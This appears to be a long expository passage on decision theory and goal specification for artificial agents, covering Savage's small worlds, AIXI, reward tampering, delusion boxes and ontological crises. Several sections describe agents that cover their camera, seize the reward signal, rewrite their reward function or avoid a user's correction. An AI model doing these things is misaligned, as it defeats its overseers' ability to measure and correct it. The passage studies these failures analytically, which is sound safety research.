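The obvious repair is to enlarge the model. Savage thought that one could usually turn a small world into a pseudo-microcosm without overwhelming difficulty. In an earlier chapter he considers a cook who has one egg that may be rotten and doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. The cook can combine the two possible conditions of the egg with the two possible answers to get four states. For the umbrella, the designer can add the weather to the states and redescribe the outcomes as "comfortable" and "soaked". Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective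 Models*, explains that neither "umbrella" nor "umbrella in the rain" is a proper consequence in a theory like Savage's, because a consequence should describe the state of the person without mentioning the state of the world.

Each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of states, so twenty of them turn one state into more than a million. It is also unclear when to stop adding questions. Modica quotes a letter to the game theorist Robert Aumann in which Savage concedes that his consequences are not ultimate, and that an ultimate analysis probably doesn't exist.

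### Links between small worlds

People usually use several small worlds at once. A household might decide about its savings in one and about a job offer in another, although a recession would affect both. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, show that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility within a small world only if lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Otherwise, the axioms lead to nonlinear rules, in which a lottery's value is not its expected utility.

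This can happen with the umbrella if we treat the gifts as one small world and the weather as another, and describe each option only by its chance of yielding the umbrella. A chance of 1 is worth 5 and a chance of 0 is worth 4, so under expected utility a chance of 1/2 must be worth 4.5. But if the even-chance option yields the umbrella when it rains and the other gift when it doesn't, it is worth 9, more than either certain gift. An observer who sees only the chances will think the person has broken the independence condition, as the people in Allais's example do.

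Bordley and Hazen recover several existing rules as special cases. One, from Allais himself, ranks lotteries by their mean and variance. Another, from David Bell, accounts for elation and disappointment when a result is better or worse than expected. Some choices that look irrational in a small model may therefore be sensible responses to something outside it. This doesn't show that people who make Allais's choices are responding to something outside the model, and the sums of money in those choices have no evident connection with anything else in their lives.

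A nonlinear rule is also a poor substitute for the missing information. If the designer raises the value of every even-chance option to 9, the agent will correctly value getting the umbrella when it rains, but will overvalue the coin by 4.5 and the reverse assignment by 9.

### The grand world as an ideal

Defenders of Savage's grand world regard it as a useful idealisation because it gives a standard for judging small models, even if nobody can describe it fully. It does this well in the umbrella case, where it gives the correct values, 9 and 0, and explains why the small model misses them, but it cannot prompt a designer to think of the weather in the first place.

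The standard becomes more important when a theory departs from expected utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent may give less weight to good results that are uncertain. If an option yields at least L, and has a probability p of yielding the higher amount H, its value is

L + r(p) × (H − L)

where r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², an even chance of improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement.

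Suppose the person can also have a poncho, worth 3 in any weather. If the model leaves out the weather and lists the umbrella as a certain 5, the umbrella ranks higher. With the weather included, the umbrella is worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so the poncho ranks higher. Entering 2.5 for the umbrella in the small model fixes this ranking but not every valuation. If a fair coin chooses between the umbrella and the poncho, the small model gives 2.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.625. In the full model, the chance of getting at least 3 is 0.75 and the chance of getting 10 is 0.25, so the value is 0.75² × 3 + 0.25² × 7 = 2.125. The small model is therefore wrong even though the coin is independent of the weather. Expected utility gives 4 in both models when the small one lists the umbrella as 5.

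Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that Buchak motivates her theory with small-world problems such as Allais's, although it is by nature a theory for the grand world. They find that, on one natural way of putting Allais's gambles into the grand world, the agent in her model seeks risk instead of avoiding it. Buchak (2017) responded in *Replies to Commentators*. The poncho calculation supports Thoma and Weisberg's general point, because the risk-weighted agent's choice depends on how finely the designer describes the outcomes.

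Modica rejects the grand-world standard. He argues that ordinary decisions aren't miniature versions of the grand one, and that theorists should study people's limited models as they are. In his theory, the agent suspects that its model has left something out. So if an act appears to lead to a good outcome in every state, the agent values the act slightly less than the outcome itself. If the outcome is bad, it values the act slightly more. This is sensible for an agent that doesn't know about the weather, but it doesn't help the agent choose between the assignments worth 9 and 0, because they still look the same to the agent and it discounts them equally.

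### Choosing with an incomplete list

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage's theory needs extending before anyone can use it in a large world. In his reading, Savage's agent starts with gut feelings rather than probabilities. It imagines everything it might later learn, asks what it would believe in each case, and adjusts these beliefs until they are consistent. Savage did something similar when he revised his answers after Allais caught him making inconsistent choices. In a large world, the agent can't finish imagining these cases and adjusting its beliefs.

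Binmore adds that consistency doesn't make beliefs accurate. For example, the agent with the small umbrella model can value both weather-based assignments at 4.5 without contradicting itself.

Binmore's extension applies when something unforeseen forces the agent to enlarge its list of states. The old events keep their probabilities, and each new event gets a lower and an upper probability. He illustrates these with an urn that contains 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is between 0 and 2/3. The agent values a gamble using an average of the two limits.

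Suppose the umbrella agent has just learned that rain matters, but doesn't know how rain is related to which gift it gets. It knows only that it has an even chance of each gift. "Umbrella and rain" then has a probability between 0 and 0.5, and so does "hat and dry weather", so the gamble's true value could be anywhere from 0 to 9. If the agent multiplies the midpoint of each range by the utility and adds the results, it gets 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.5 again. Binmore prefers the geometric mean, which is 0 whenever the lower limit is 0 and would therefore make the gamble worthless. His method is a useful way to record what the agent doesn't know, but the agent still needs to observe some rainy days to find out how rain and the gifts are related.

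Henry Brighton and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that simple decision rules can do better than expected-utility calculations in large worlds. A person could take the umbrella when the sky is dark and the hat when it isn't. If the sky is a correct guide four days in five, this rule is worth 7.2, and the person needs no probabilities or utilities to follow it. A rule like this can also beat a more detailed model when data are scarce. After twenty days, a model that distinguishes twenty kinds of sky has about one day of evidence for each, whereas the simple rule may have ten dark days and ten bright ones.

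The rule depends on a good choice of cue. It beats always taking the umbrella only if the sky predicts the weather correctly more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56 per cent. In a city where smog darkens the sky, the prediction may be correct half the time, which would make the rule worth 4.5. Someone still has to judge whether the cue suits the place, much as they would have to judge whether a small model does.

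Another simple rule is to be cautious. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2013) interpret the precautionary principle as a guide for limited decision-makers who may face unfavourable surprises. An agent that suspects its model is missing something might take the poncho, which is always worth at least 3. On average, the poncho is worth 2 less than the umbrella and 6 less than having the right item in each kind of weather. In *Bounded Rationality and Small Worlds*, Grant and Quiggin ask when a limited picture of the world is adequate for a particular decision. This is more practical than asking whether the picture is adequate in general, because the same umbrella model is adequate for a coin toss but useless for a choice that follows the weather.

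### Revising utilities after a discovery

When an agent discovers new outcomes, its utility function has no entries for them. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) extends Savage's theory to agents whose lists of states and outcomes change. He gives axioms under which the agent maximises expected utility before and after each change and revises its utilities and probabilities by fixed rules. The utilities of outcomes that remain on the list may change, but only by a change in the scale's zero point and unit. The probabilities of events that remain on the list all change by the same factor.

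Suppose the agent's list of outcomes includes having nothing, a scarf or the poncho, with utilities 0, 1 and 3, as well as the umbrella and the hat. The agent then discovers that the weather matters, so it replaces "umbrella" with "umbrella in rain" and "umbrella in dry weather", and splits "hat" the same way. If having nothing is still worth 0 on the new scale and the scarf is now worth 2, the poncho must be worth 6. None of the four new outcomes was on the old list, so the rule doesn't provide their utilities, and somebody has to supply the 10, 0, 0 and 8.

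The umbrella's old value would constrain the new ones if it had to be their average, as 5 is the average of 10 and 0. Dietrich calls agents "classical" if their utilities always fit together in this way, but he doubts that real agents are. An agent that had never thought about rain could hardly have averaged over rain and dry weather. In the table above, the designer knew about the weather and calculated the 5 before removing it from the model, whereas a designer who had overlooked the weather would have had to guess the umbrella's value.

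His axioms also require the agent to rank its outcomes the same way whichever event occurs. An agent that knows about rain but still lists its outcomes as "umbrella" and "hat" can satisfy this by wrongly believing that the umbrella is better in all weather. Dietrich's rules keep the agent's preferences orderly while it learns, but don't ensure that it notices what matters. The designer can name the new outcomes in this example, but may not be able to when an artificial agent changes its own ontology.

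### Making the world fit the model

The designer can also leave the model small and restrict what the agent can do, so that the model stays accurate. A chess program submits a move, and the software that runs the game rejects anything illegal. The program can't knock over the board or distract its opponent, so its model doesn't need to include those acts. Binmore says that a game counts as a small world "almost by definition", and these restrictions make the program's actual environment a small world too.

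Savage's lottery drum suggests a related method, controlling the source of chance. If the designer puts the umbrella agent in a windowless room and hands out the gifts by tossing a coin, the weather can't affect who gets what, so the covariance is zero and the small model is correct. The designer doesn't need to know that the weather is the missing factor, because the coin is also unrelated to traffic, illness and everything else outside.

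A confined agent loses whatever it could have gained from the information it no longer has. In the windowless room, the best it can do is take the umbrella every time, which is worth 5, while an agent that can see the sky could get 9. The chess program loses nothing, because its goal lies entirely on the board. A coffee vending machine is somewhere in between. Its designer can define success as a certain volume of liquid from a certain nozzle into a cup in a fixed position, and so avoid most of the difficulties of "I have coffee". But people then have to refill the machine, carry the cup and complain when the coffee tastes wrong.

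The model can be wrong even if the machine does nothing unusual. If someone fills the coffee container with soup powder, the model will still count each cup as a success. The designer limited the machine's actions, but the model's accuracy also depends on people stocking the machine correctly.

A short list of permitted acts doesn't guarantee a small world. A trading program may be limited to valid orders, much as a chess program is limited to legal moves. Suppose its model assumes a share price of €100 however many shares it buys. If it orders 10,000 and the price climbs steadily to €102 as it buys, it pays about €101 each, or about €10,000 more than predicted. The same problem affects a system that only gives advice, sometimes called tool AI, since people can act on its advice anywhere.

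Finally, the barrier may have a hole. If a fault in the game software lets a badly formatted move change the position on the board, the chess program has an act that its model omits. A person playing ordinary chess might never find it, but a program that tries millions of inputs and keeps whatever wins easily could. The rules of chess don't describe the software that receives the moves, so the designer has to check that software as well.

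## Choosing what the function measures: sensor readings or states of the world

In computer Go, the program receives the complete position after every move. Its input is the same as the state of the board, so a rule that scores one also scores the other. The two can differ if a robot plays on a wooden board and reads the position through a camera. If the rule scores the camera image, a photograph of a won game placed in front of the lens counts as a win.

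Most machines that act in the physical world can sense only part of their surroundings, so whoever writes the goal has to decide what the function takes as its input. The agent can add up a reward that arrives from outside, or it can compute a score from either its observations or the state of the world according to its world-model.

### A cleaning robot with a camera

Suppose a robot in a dirty room can either clean the room or cover its own camera. Cleaning succeeds with probability 0.8, and the camera then correctly shows whether any dirt remains. Covering the camera leaves the room dirty, but the camera always shows "no dirt".

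| | Expected score if "no dirt" on the camera counts as 1 | Expected score if a clean room counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the camera | 1.0 | 0 |

A cleaning robot will cover its camera if its goal function scores what the camera shows, but will clean the room if the function scores the state of the room. Both robots can have the same accurate world-model, which predicts that the floor will still be dirty after the camera is covered. This prediction doesn't affect the first robot's choice, because its function scores only observations. A less capable robot with the same function would have cleaned the room if it hadn't discovered that a covered camera shows no dirt.

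The robot can't look up the true state of the room, so it has to use the probability its world-model gives to "clean". The 0 in the table is therefore only as reliable as the model. If the model wrongly gives a probability of 0.9 to the theory that covering the camera removes dirt, covering the camera scores 0.9 and the robot does it. Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that a bad model also causes much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

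### Rewards and observations

Hutter's AIXI, which maximises its expected total reward, treats the world as an unknown computer program. It initially gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops every program that fails to reproduce its history so far and uses the rest to predict its rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using these weights, although other agents can earn more in some environments.

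The designer of such an agent doesn't need to describe the world, but something has to supply the rewards. Suppose a person presses a button whenever the room is clean, and the button sends a reward of 1. Programs in which the reward follows from the clean room then fit the history as well as programs in which it follows from the button. If the robot presses the button itself and a reward arrives, only the second kind still fits. Pressing the button is then a better strategy than cleaning, because AIXI maximises the reward regardless of its source.

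Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) makes this objection to reinforcement learning in general. Dewey argues that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected rewards, which doesn't match human goals. He proposes that the agent instead compute utility from its history of interactions. A designer who is unsure which utility function to use can supply several, and the agent weights each by its probability given what the agent has observed. If a function that counts only the floor has a probability of 0.7 and one that also counts the shelves has a probability of 0.3, a history that ends with a clean floor and dusty shelves scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

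*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function of the history, and proves that an optimal policy exists. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough initial stretch of history determines the utility as closely as one likes. A discounted sum of scores meets this condition, but a function that is 1 if the robot never breaks a cup and 0 otherwise doesn't, because the robot could always break one later. The theory of ideal agents therefore no longer depends on a reward channel. But the function still takes actions and observations as input, and the proof doesn't show how to write one that means "the room is clean".

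### Agents that falsify their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would cover the camera. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the environment and a small program to the box. The box runs this program on the environment's output and passes the result to the agent. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything.

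They considered four agents, each patterned on AIXI but with a different utility function:

- A reward-seeking agent, whose utility is the reward in its latest observation, sets the box to output a reward of 1 at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent, which scores 1 once its observations meet some condition, has the box produce the shortest series of observations that meets it.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 for each input it predicts correctly, has the box produce something easy to predict.
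- A knowledge-seeking agent scores more highly the more possible environments its history rules out. It doesn't use the box consistently, because data it has written itself tell it nothing about the environment behind the box.

The agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists before using it is worthwhile. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects from acting honestly if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Acting honestly is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The reward-seeker therefore uses the box at the latest when

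P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

For a cleaning robot that expects 0.8, this gives 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The goal-seeker may need far less confidence, because its utility halves with each step of delay. If it could meet its condition with three faked observations, or in ten steps without faking, it uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

Ring and Orseau make strong assumptions. Their agents have unlimited computing power and have explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. The environment can't read the program in the box, so nobody can notice the deception and respond to it. Ring and Orseau also offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only an agent that already knows its true environment, though they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

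Using the box also affects the agents differently. The reward-seeker only needs to replace the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they lose that information. This matters once the environment can rewrite the agent's program, as Ring and Orseau suppose in the second half of their paper. In a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent then acts just like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program unchanged, because it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as its program is intact.

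They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But such an agent would be bad at cleaning, because it would investigate the dirt for as long as there was something to learn and would have no reason to remove it.

### Scoring the world-model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a method that would work for ordinary goals. He noticed that he could judge his dogs to be reasonably happy while they were out of sight, because he believed they were resting in the kitchen. Watching a film doesn't change his view of how they are, since what he sees on the screen updates his picture of a make-believe world. He proposed that artificial agents should compute utility in the same two steps. The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h, and then scores the states in that model:

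u(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u(h, z), summed over all histories z of the model's internal states

For the cleaning robot, z only needs to record whether the room ends up clean, so the sum for cleaning is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would leave its sensors alone. A hidden variable, either true or false, keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. The agent observes the variable through a single reading and guesses the next value at each step. It can also override the reading with any value. During a training period, it finds that the reading returns to its earlier value after a brief override. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the agent's model includes a separate variable for it.

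The agent then scores 1 whenever its guess matches the variable in its model. If it watches the reading, it can be sure of three guesses in every four and has an even chance on the other, which averages (3 × 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it keeps overriding the reading, it averages 0.5, so it leaves the reading alone. An agent that scored 1 for matching the reading instead could average 1 by overriding the reading with its own guess every time.

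The same holds for the cleaning robot if it needs to see in order to clean. Suppose the dirt is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and the robot has time for only one. With a clear camera it finds the right room and scores 0.8, but with a covered one it scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The function contains no term for the camera, so the robot keeps it clear only because the view is useful. Hibbard therefore notes an exception for a world without chance events, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything that follows and gains nothing from further observations. Covering the camera would then be harmless, as long as the model really was accurate.

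Hibbard supports his method with two examples of this kind, each with only three true-or-false variables, and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. But the examples do refute the idea that every agent that maximises utility will deceive itself when it can.

### How much the designer has to know

A function of modelled states has to refer to something in the model, which the agent may not have learned yet when the designer writes the function. Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

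1. The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. The designer can program the model in advance and write the function in its terms.
2. The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. Hibbard puts the physical world here. The function then contains specifications, such as descriptions or images, for the agent to match against structures in the model it learns.
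3. The designer knows nothing about the environment. It is then impossible to define a model-based utility function.

A function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise measures a state of the world. The specification might include his name, address and photographs. The agent has to find the part of its model that fits these details, and then the part that represents his health. It may find no match, or several. For the cleaning robot, pictures of dusty floors might match one variable for dust and another for the grey pattern on the carpet. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist and doesn't describe them, so his paper leaves out much of the difficulty of writing the goal.

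Hibbard argues that using rewards instead does not avoid the third case, because a signal that accurately reflects what the agent should do already contains a good deal of knowledge about the environment. Someone had to make the button match the state of the room. A function of observations has the same problem, because a designer who knows nothing about the world can't tell which observations are good.

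### Counting paperclips

A standard example in discussions of AI risk is an agent that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. The goal is easy to state in words, but choosing the function's input is hard.

If the function counts paperclips in the agent's current observations, clips out of view add nothing to the total. Suppose the agent is looking at 1,000 clips and would have to turn away from them to run a machine that makes ten more. The count would drop to zero while it worked. Depending on how much the later clips would add to its total, the agent may score higher by continuing to look at the ones it has. The designer also has to know in advance what a very large number of paperclips, perhaps spread over many planets, would look like through the agent's sensors. And if the agent adds an infrared camera or switches off a sensor for repairs, the function may no longer give sensible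 numbers.

A designer can repair some of this by hand. The function could record each clip the agent has seen and subtract any that the agent later sees destroyed. But it then also needs rules for clips that rust, clips that someone carries off and clips the agent has counted twice, and each rule the designer adds is another piece of a world-model.

If the function reads the paperclip count from the agent's own world-model, clips out of view still count, and a new camera causes no trouble once the agent has learned how its images relate to the model. But the designer must know how the model will represent a paperclip. In a learned model, that representation may be a pattern across thousands of numbers that nobody has examined, and it may change as the agent learns more. A reward signal avoids both problems, but someone has to count the clips and send the reward, and the agent can get more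 reward by taking over the signal than by making clips.

### Tampering with the function and with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent might tamper with its reward. In function tampering, the agent changes the reward function itself, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, for example by rewriting it to give 1 for every image. In input tampering, the agent changes the information the function receives, for example by covering the camera. Function tampering is at least plausible, because some versions of a *Super Mario* game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves.

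An agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid illustrates function tampering. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the reward function starts out reversed, with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the signs. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both numbers to +1 and push everything into the goal area. Two rocks and a diamond there then give a reward of 3 at each step, although the user's intended function would give −1.

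The remedy is for the agent to judge every predicted future by the reward function it has now. At time k, it replaces the sum on the left with the sum on the right:

Σ R(state at t; function at t) → Σ R(state at t; function at k)

Switching the signs no longer raises the score, because the agent scores the future with the old signs. Whether the agent avoids correction depends on how it predicts its own later choices. If it takes into account that a corrected function will lead it to collect diamonds, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But such an agent also won't protect its function from accidental changes.

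Everitt and colleagues prove this for reward functions that score only the state of the world and affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's function and treated the robot better when they liked what they read, the robot would again have a reason to change the function.

None of this stops the robot from covering its camera. A robot that scores future images by its current function still gives 1 to any image without dirt, including one from a covered camera. Everitt and colleagues add that the incentive to cover the camera is weaker if the robot also needs it to find its way around. If a separate camera on the ceiling supplies the score, the robot loses nothing by covering it.

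One remedy for input tampering is a reward function that takes the whole history of actions and observations, so it can give 0 to any history in which the robot covers its camera. Provably, some function of this kind always avoids the problem, as long as there is a fixed plan that reliably does the task. The simplest such function rewards the agent only for following that plan exactly, but a designer who knows the plan could just program it. A more useful function would have to rule out covering the camera, switching off the light, parking under the bed and everything else that hides dirt.

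The other remedy, Hibbard's, has the advantage that the world-model can predict these consequences without a list. If the model predicts that the dirt will still be there in the dark, switching off the light scores 0. But Hibbard's agent builds its model entirely from its past actions and observations, and as Everitt and colleagues note, a summary of that history can't contain more information than the history itself. If a child slips a perfect photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens and the robot has no way to detect it, a function of modelled states will also give the wrong score.

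The method also needs a function that correctly identifies which states in the model are clean. If it wrongly classifies some states as clean, the agent can score highly by bringing those about. The model must represent the dirt, too. A model that learns only by predicting the camera's images gains no accuracy by representing dirt under a sofa that never moves, since no image will ever show it. If the robot can move the sofa, the designer can require it to look underneath before the room counts as clean.

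## Keeping the goal fixed when the agent's model of the world changes

A function that scores the states of a world-model can use only the terms the model uses to describe them, and an agent may replace those terms as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that was taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The function still takes the speeds of atoms as input, but the new model doesn't contain them.

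A goal that refers only to sensor readings avoids this crisis because the list of possible readings stays the same, but it gives the agent a reason to cover its camera if doing so produces the readings it prefers. Economists' rules for growing awareness, such as Dietrich's, require someone to supply the utilities of new outcomes, whereas de Blanc wanted a procedure that would calculate them.

### Translating a utility function from one model to another

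De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. Each action has a table giving the probability of moving from any state to any other, and one more table gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and readings.

The programmer's utility function U covers only the old states. De Blanc therefore looks for a map, φ, that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state s is then an average:

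new utility of s = Σ φ(o given s) × U(o), summed over all old states o

Suppose the old model has two states, "warm" with utility 1 and "cold" with utility 0. If φ maps a new state to "warm" with probability 0.7 and to "cold" with probability 0.3, the new state has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The agent will prefer it to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a state that maps entirely to "warm" and a 40 per cent chance of one that maps entirely to "cold", because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6.

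The result depends on how the agent chooses φ. De Blanc wants the choice to rest on the structure of the two models and to ignore the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical it should come close to doing so. He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not exactly undo the first. He then judges the pair of maps by how well each model can stand in for the other:

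1. Start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same in the other direction, starting from a state in the old model.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises a prediction for giving low probability to states that are likely under the other model. If the new model gives the next state a probability of 1 and the translated prediction gives it 0.7, the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the translated prediction gives it 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. A program adds up the penalties for all states and actions, then adjusts both maps in small steps to reduce the total.

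De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, φ matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as desired.

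If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent knows where it is in either case. The 0.5 measures how closely the middle square resembles an old one, but the method treats that resemblance as a chance of success. The 0.7 for the new temperature state arises the same way. The person who wanted the room warm might have given that state a utility of 1 or 0, but the calculation doesn't take their judgment into account.

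De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. His own thermostat example, with its vast number of atomic states, is far too large for it. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths or a change of sensors. The program found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so even in the corridor example a single run might have returned a worse map.

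The method can also fail in a tiny world. Suppose a switch toggles a lamp in a sealed box, no sensor registers the lamp, and the agent's goal is to have it on. If the agent moves to a new model with two states of the same structure, it can match them with "on" and "off" in two ways. Both matches fit perfectly, but one reverses the goal. De Blanc's criterion ignores the names of states by design, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two matches.

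### A simple goal that is hard to find

A goal may be hard to specify because it is complicated, like a full account of what makes a human life go well. It may also be simple but hard to locate in the agent's model. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the diamond maximiser to study the second difficulty without the first. This agent's goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives the agent unlimited computing power and no rivals so that other problems don't interfere.

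Two things can still go wrong. The substrate may be unknown, meaning that the designer doesn't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. One can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may themselves be made of something unknown. The representation may also be unknown, meaning that the designer doesn't know how the agent's model represents a diamond, even if they know exactly what a diamond is.

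AIXI shows how bad the second problem can be. Its hypotheses are programs, and a designer can match their output with the webcam's, but the inside of a program has no fixed format. Even if a program modeled the world accurately to the atom, there would be no general rule for reading off the number of diamonds. Another program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants work out the predictions, and the utility function would then have to find the idea of a diamond in their thoughts.

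A designer could respond by requiring all of the agent's hypotheses to use the same format. Arbital describes "AIXI-atomic", which considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that a simple count of carbon bonds works in all of them. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that its universe is fundamentally quantum, because it has no such hypothesis. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and nobody can say what that would lead it to do in ours.

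The agent would behave like one that believes in quantum worlds but gives them all the same utility. Suppose such an agent gives quantum worlds a probability of 0.999 and a utility of 0, and worlds with basic atoms a probability of 0.001. One plan makes a million tonnes of diamond if the world is quantum and none otherwise. Another makes a single gram if the world has basic atoms. The first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.001 grams of diamond, so the agent chooses the second.

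An agent with common sense would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding". Its claim that nobody has even a candidate formula for the step is slightly too strong, because de Blanc offers one for small finite models, though his method wouldn't apply to the programs that AIXI considers.

The problem would probably arise well before an agent discovered new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and would only occasionally connect the two. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without changing its theory of physics, and a function written for the old representation would then stop working.

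Rebinding can also raise questions about what the designer wants. An agent that learns about neutrons will find that carbon-14 atoms have two more neutrons than ordinary carbon atoms but form the same bonds. A goal written in terms of "carbon atoms" before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. The answer hardly matters for diamonds, but Arbital compares the question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once one knows which parts of a human mind it has and lacks.

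Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models in a readable form, such as networks of causes and effects. A program could then search each new model for something that fits a description of carbon, with six each of three smaller parts and bonds to four things like itself. Alternatively, it could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If the search finds several candidates, the agent could ask its programmers. But the agent's definition of "programmer" may mention carbon atoms, and then it also has to find what "programmer" refers to in the new model.

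One commenter on the page thinks the toy example creates the problem, because nobody expects to build a useful agent by writing a model of physics and pointing to the diamonds in it. An agent that learned what "programmer" means from its observations could use the same mechanism to learn what the word means under a new theory. This objection is a good reason not to write goals the way AIXI-atomic's designer does. But the commenter still accepts that there is "some real problem" about getting agents to care about things in the world. A mechanism for learning words would also have to deal with carbon-14.

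### Attaching value to propositions

AIXI-atomic's utility function takes a complete universe as its input. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues that rational preferences don't require such a function. He rejects a view he calls "reductive utility", in which a world is a complete physical configuration and a utility function gives each world a number that a computer can calculate as accurately as one likes. Under this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, the agent's utility function has to identify beauty from the configuration of quarks.

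Demski prefers a framework from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions. The utilities must fit together when the agent divides a proposition into cases. If X and Y can't both be true, then

U(X or Y) = (P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)) ÷ (P(X) + P(Y))

Suppose "the room is warm and dry" has probability 0.3 and utility 10, and "the room is warm and damp" has probability 0.1 and utility 2. "The room is warm" must then have a utility of (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.4 = 8. The agent could also have started by assigning 8 to "the room is warm" and distinguished dry from damp later. It can keep dividing propositions into more specific ones indefinitely, and never needs a list of complete worlds. Quarks are no more basic than tables here, since the agent infers both from its senses.

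The framework also allows some preferences that reductive utility rules out. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from an endless record of days, because after any number of days without a press, the agent might press the button the next day. The agent can still calculate its expected utility. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will eventually press the button, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and this falls with each day it delays.

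In the thermostat example, Demski's approach lets the agent keep the proposition "the room is warm", with a utility of 8, while it learns quantum physics. It no longer has to derive that utility from the movement of atoms. A reviewer commenting below the essay agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution here. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their utilities. The objection is sound. The old physics determined which states counted as warm, and if nothing in the new model does, the agent assigns a utility of 8 to a sentence whose truth it can't assess.

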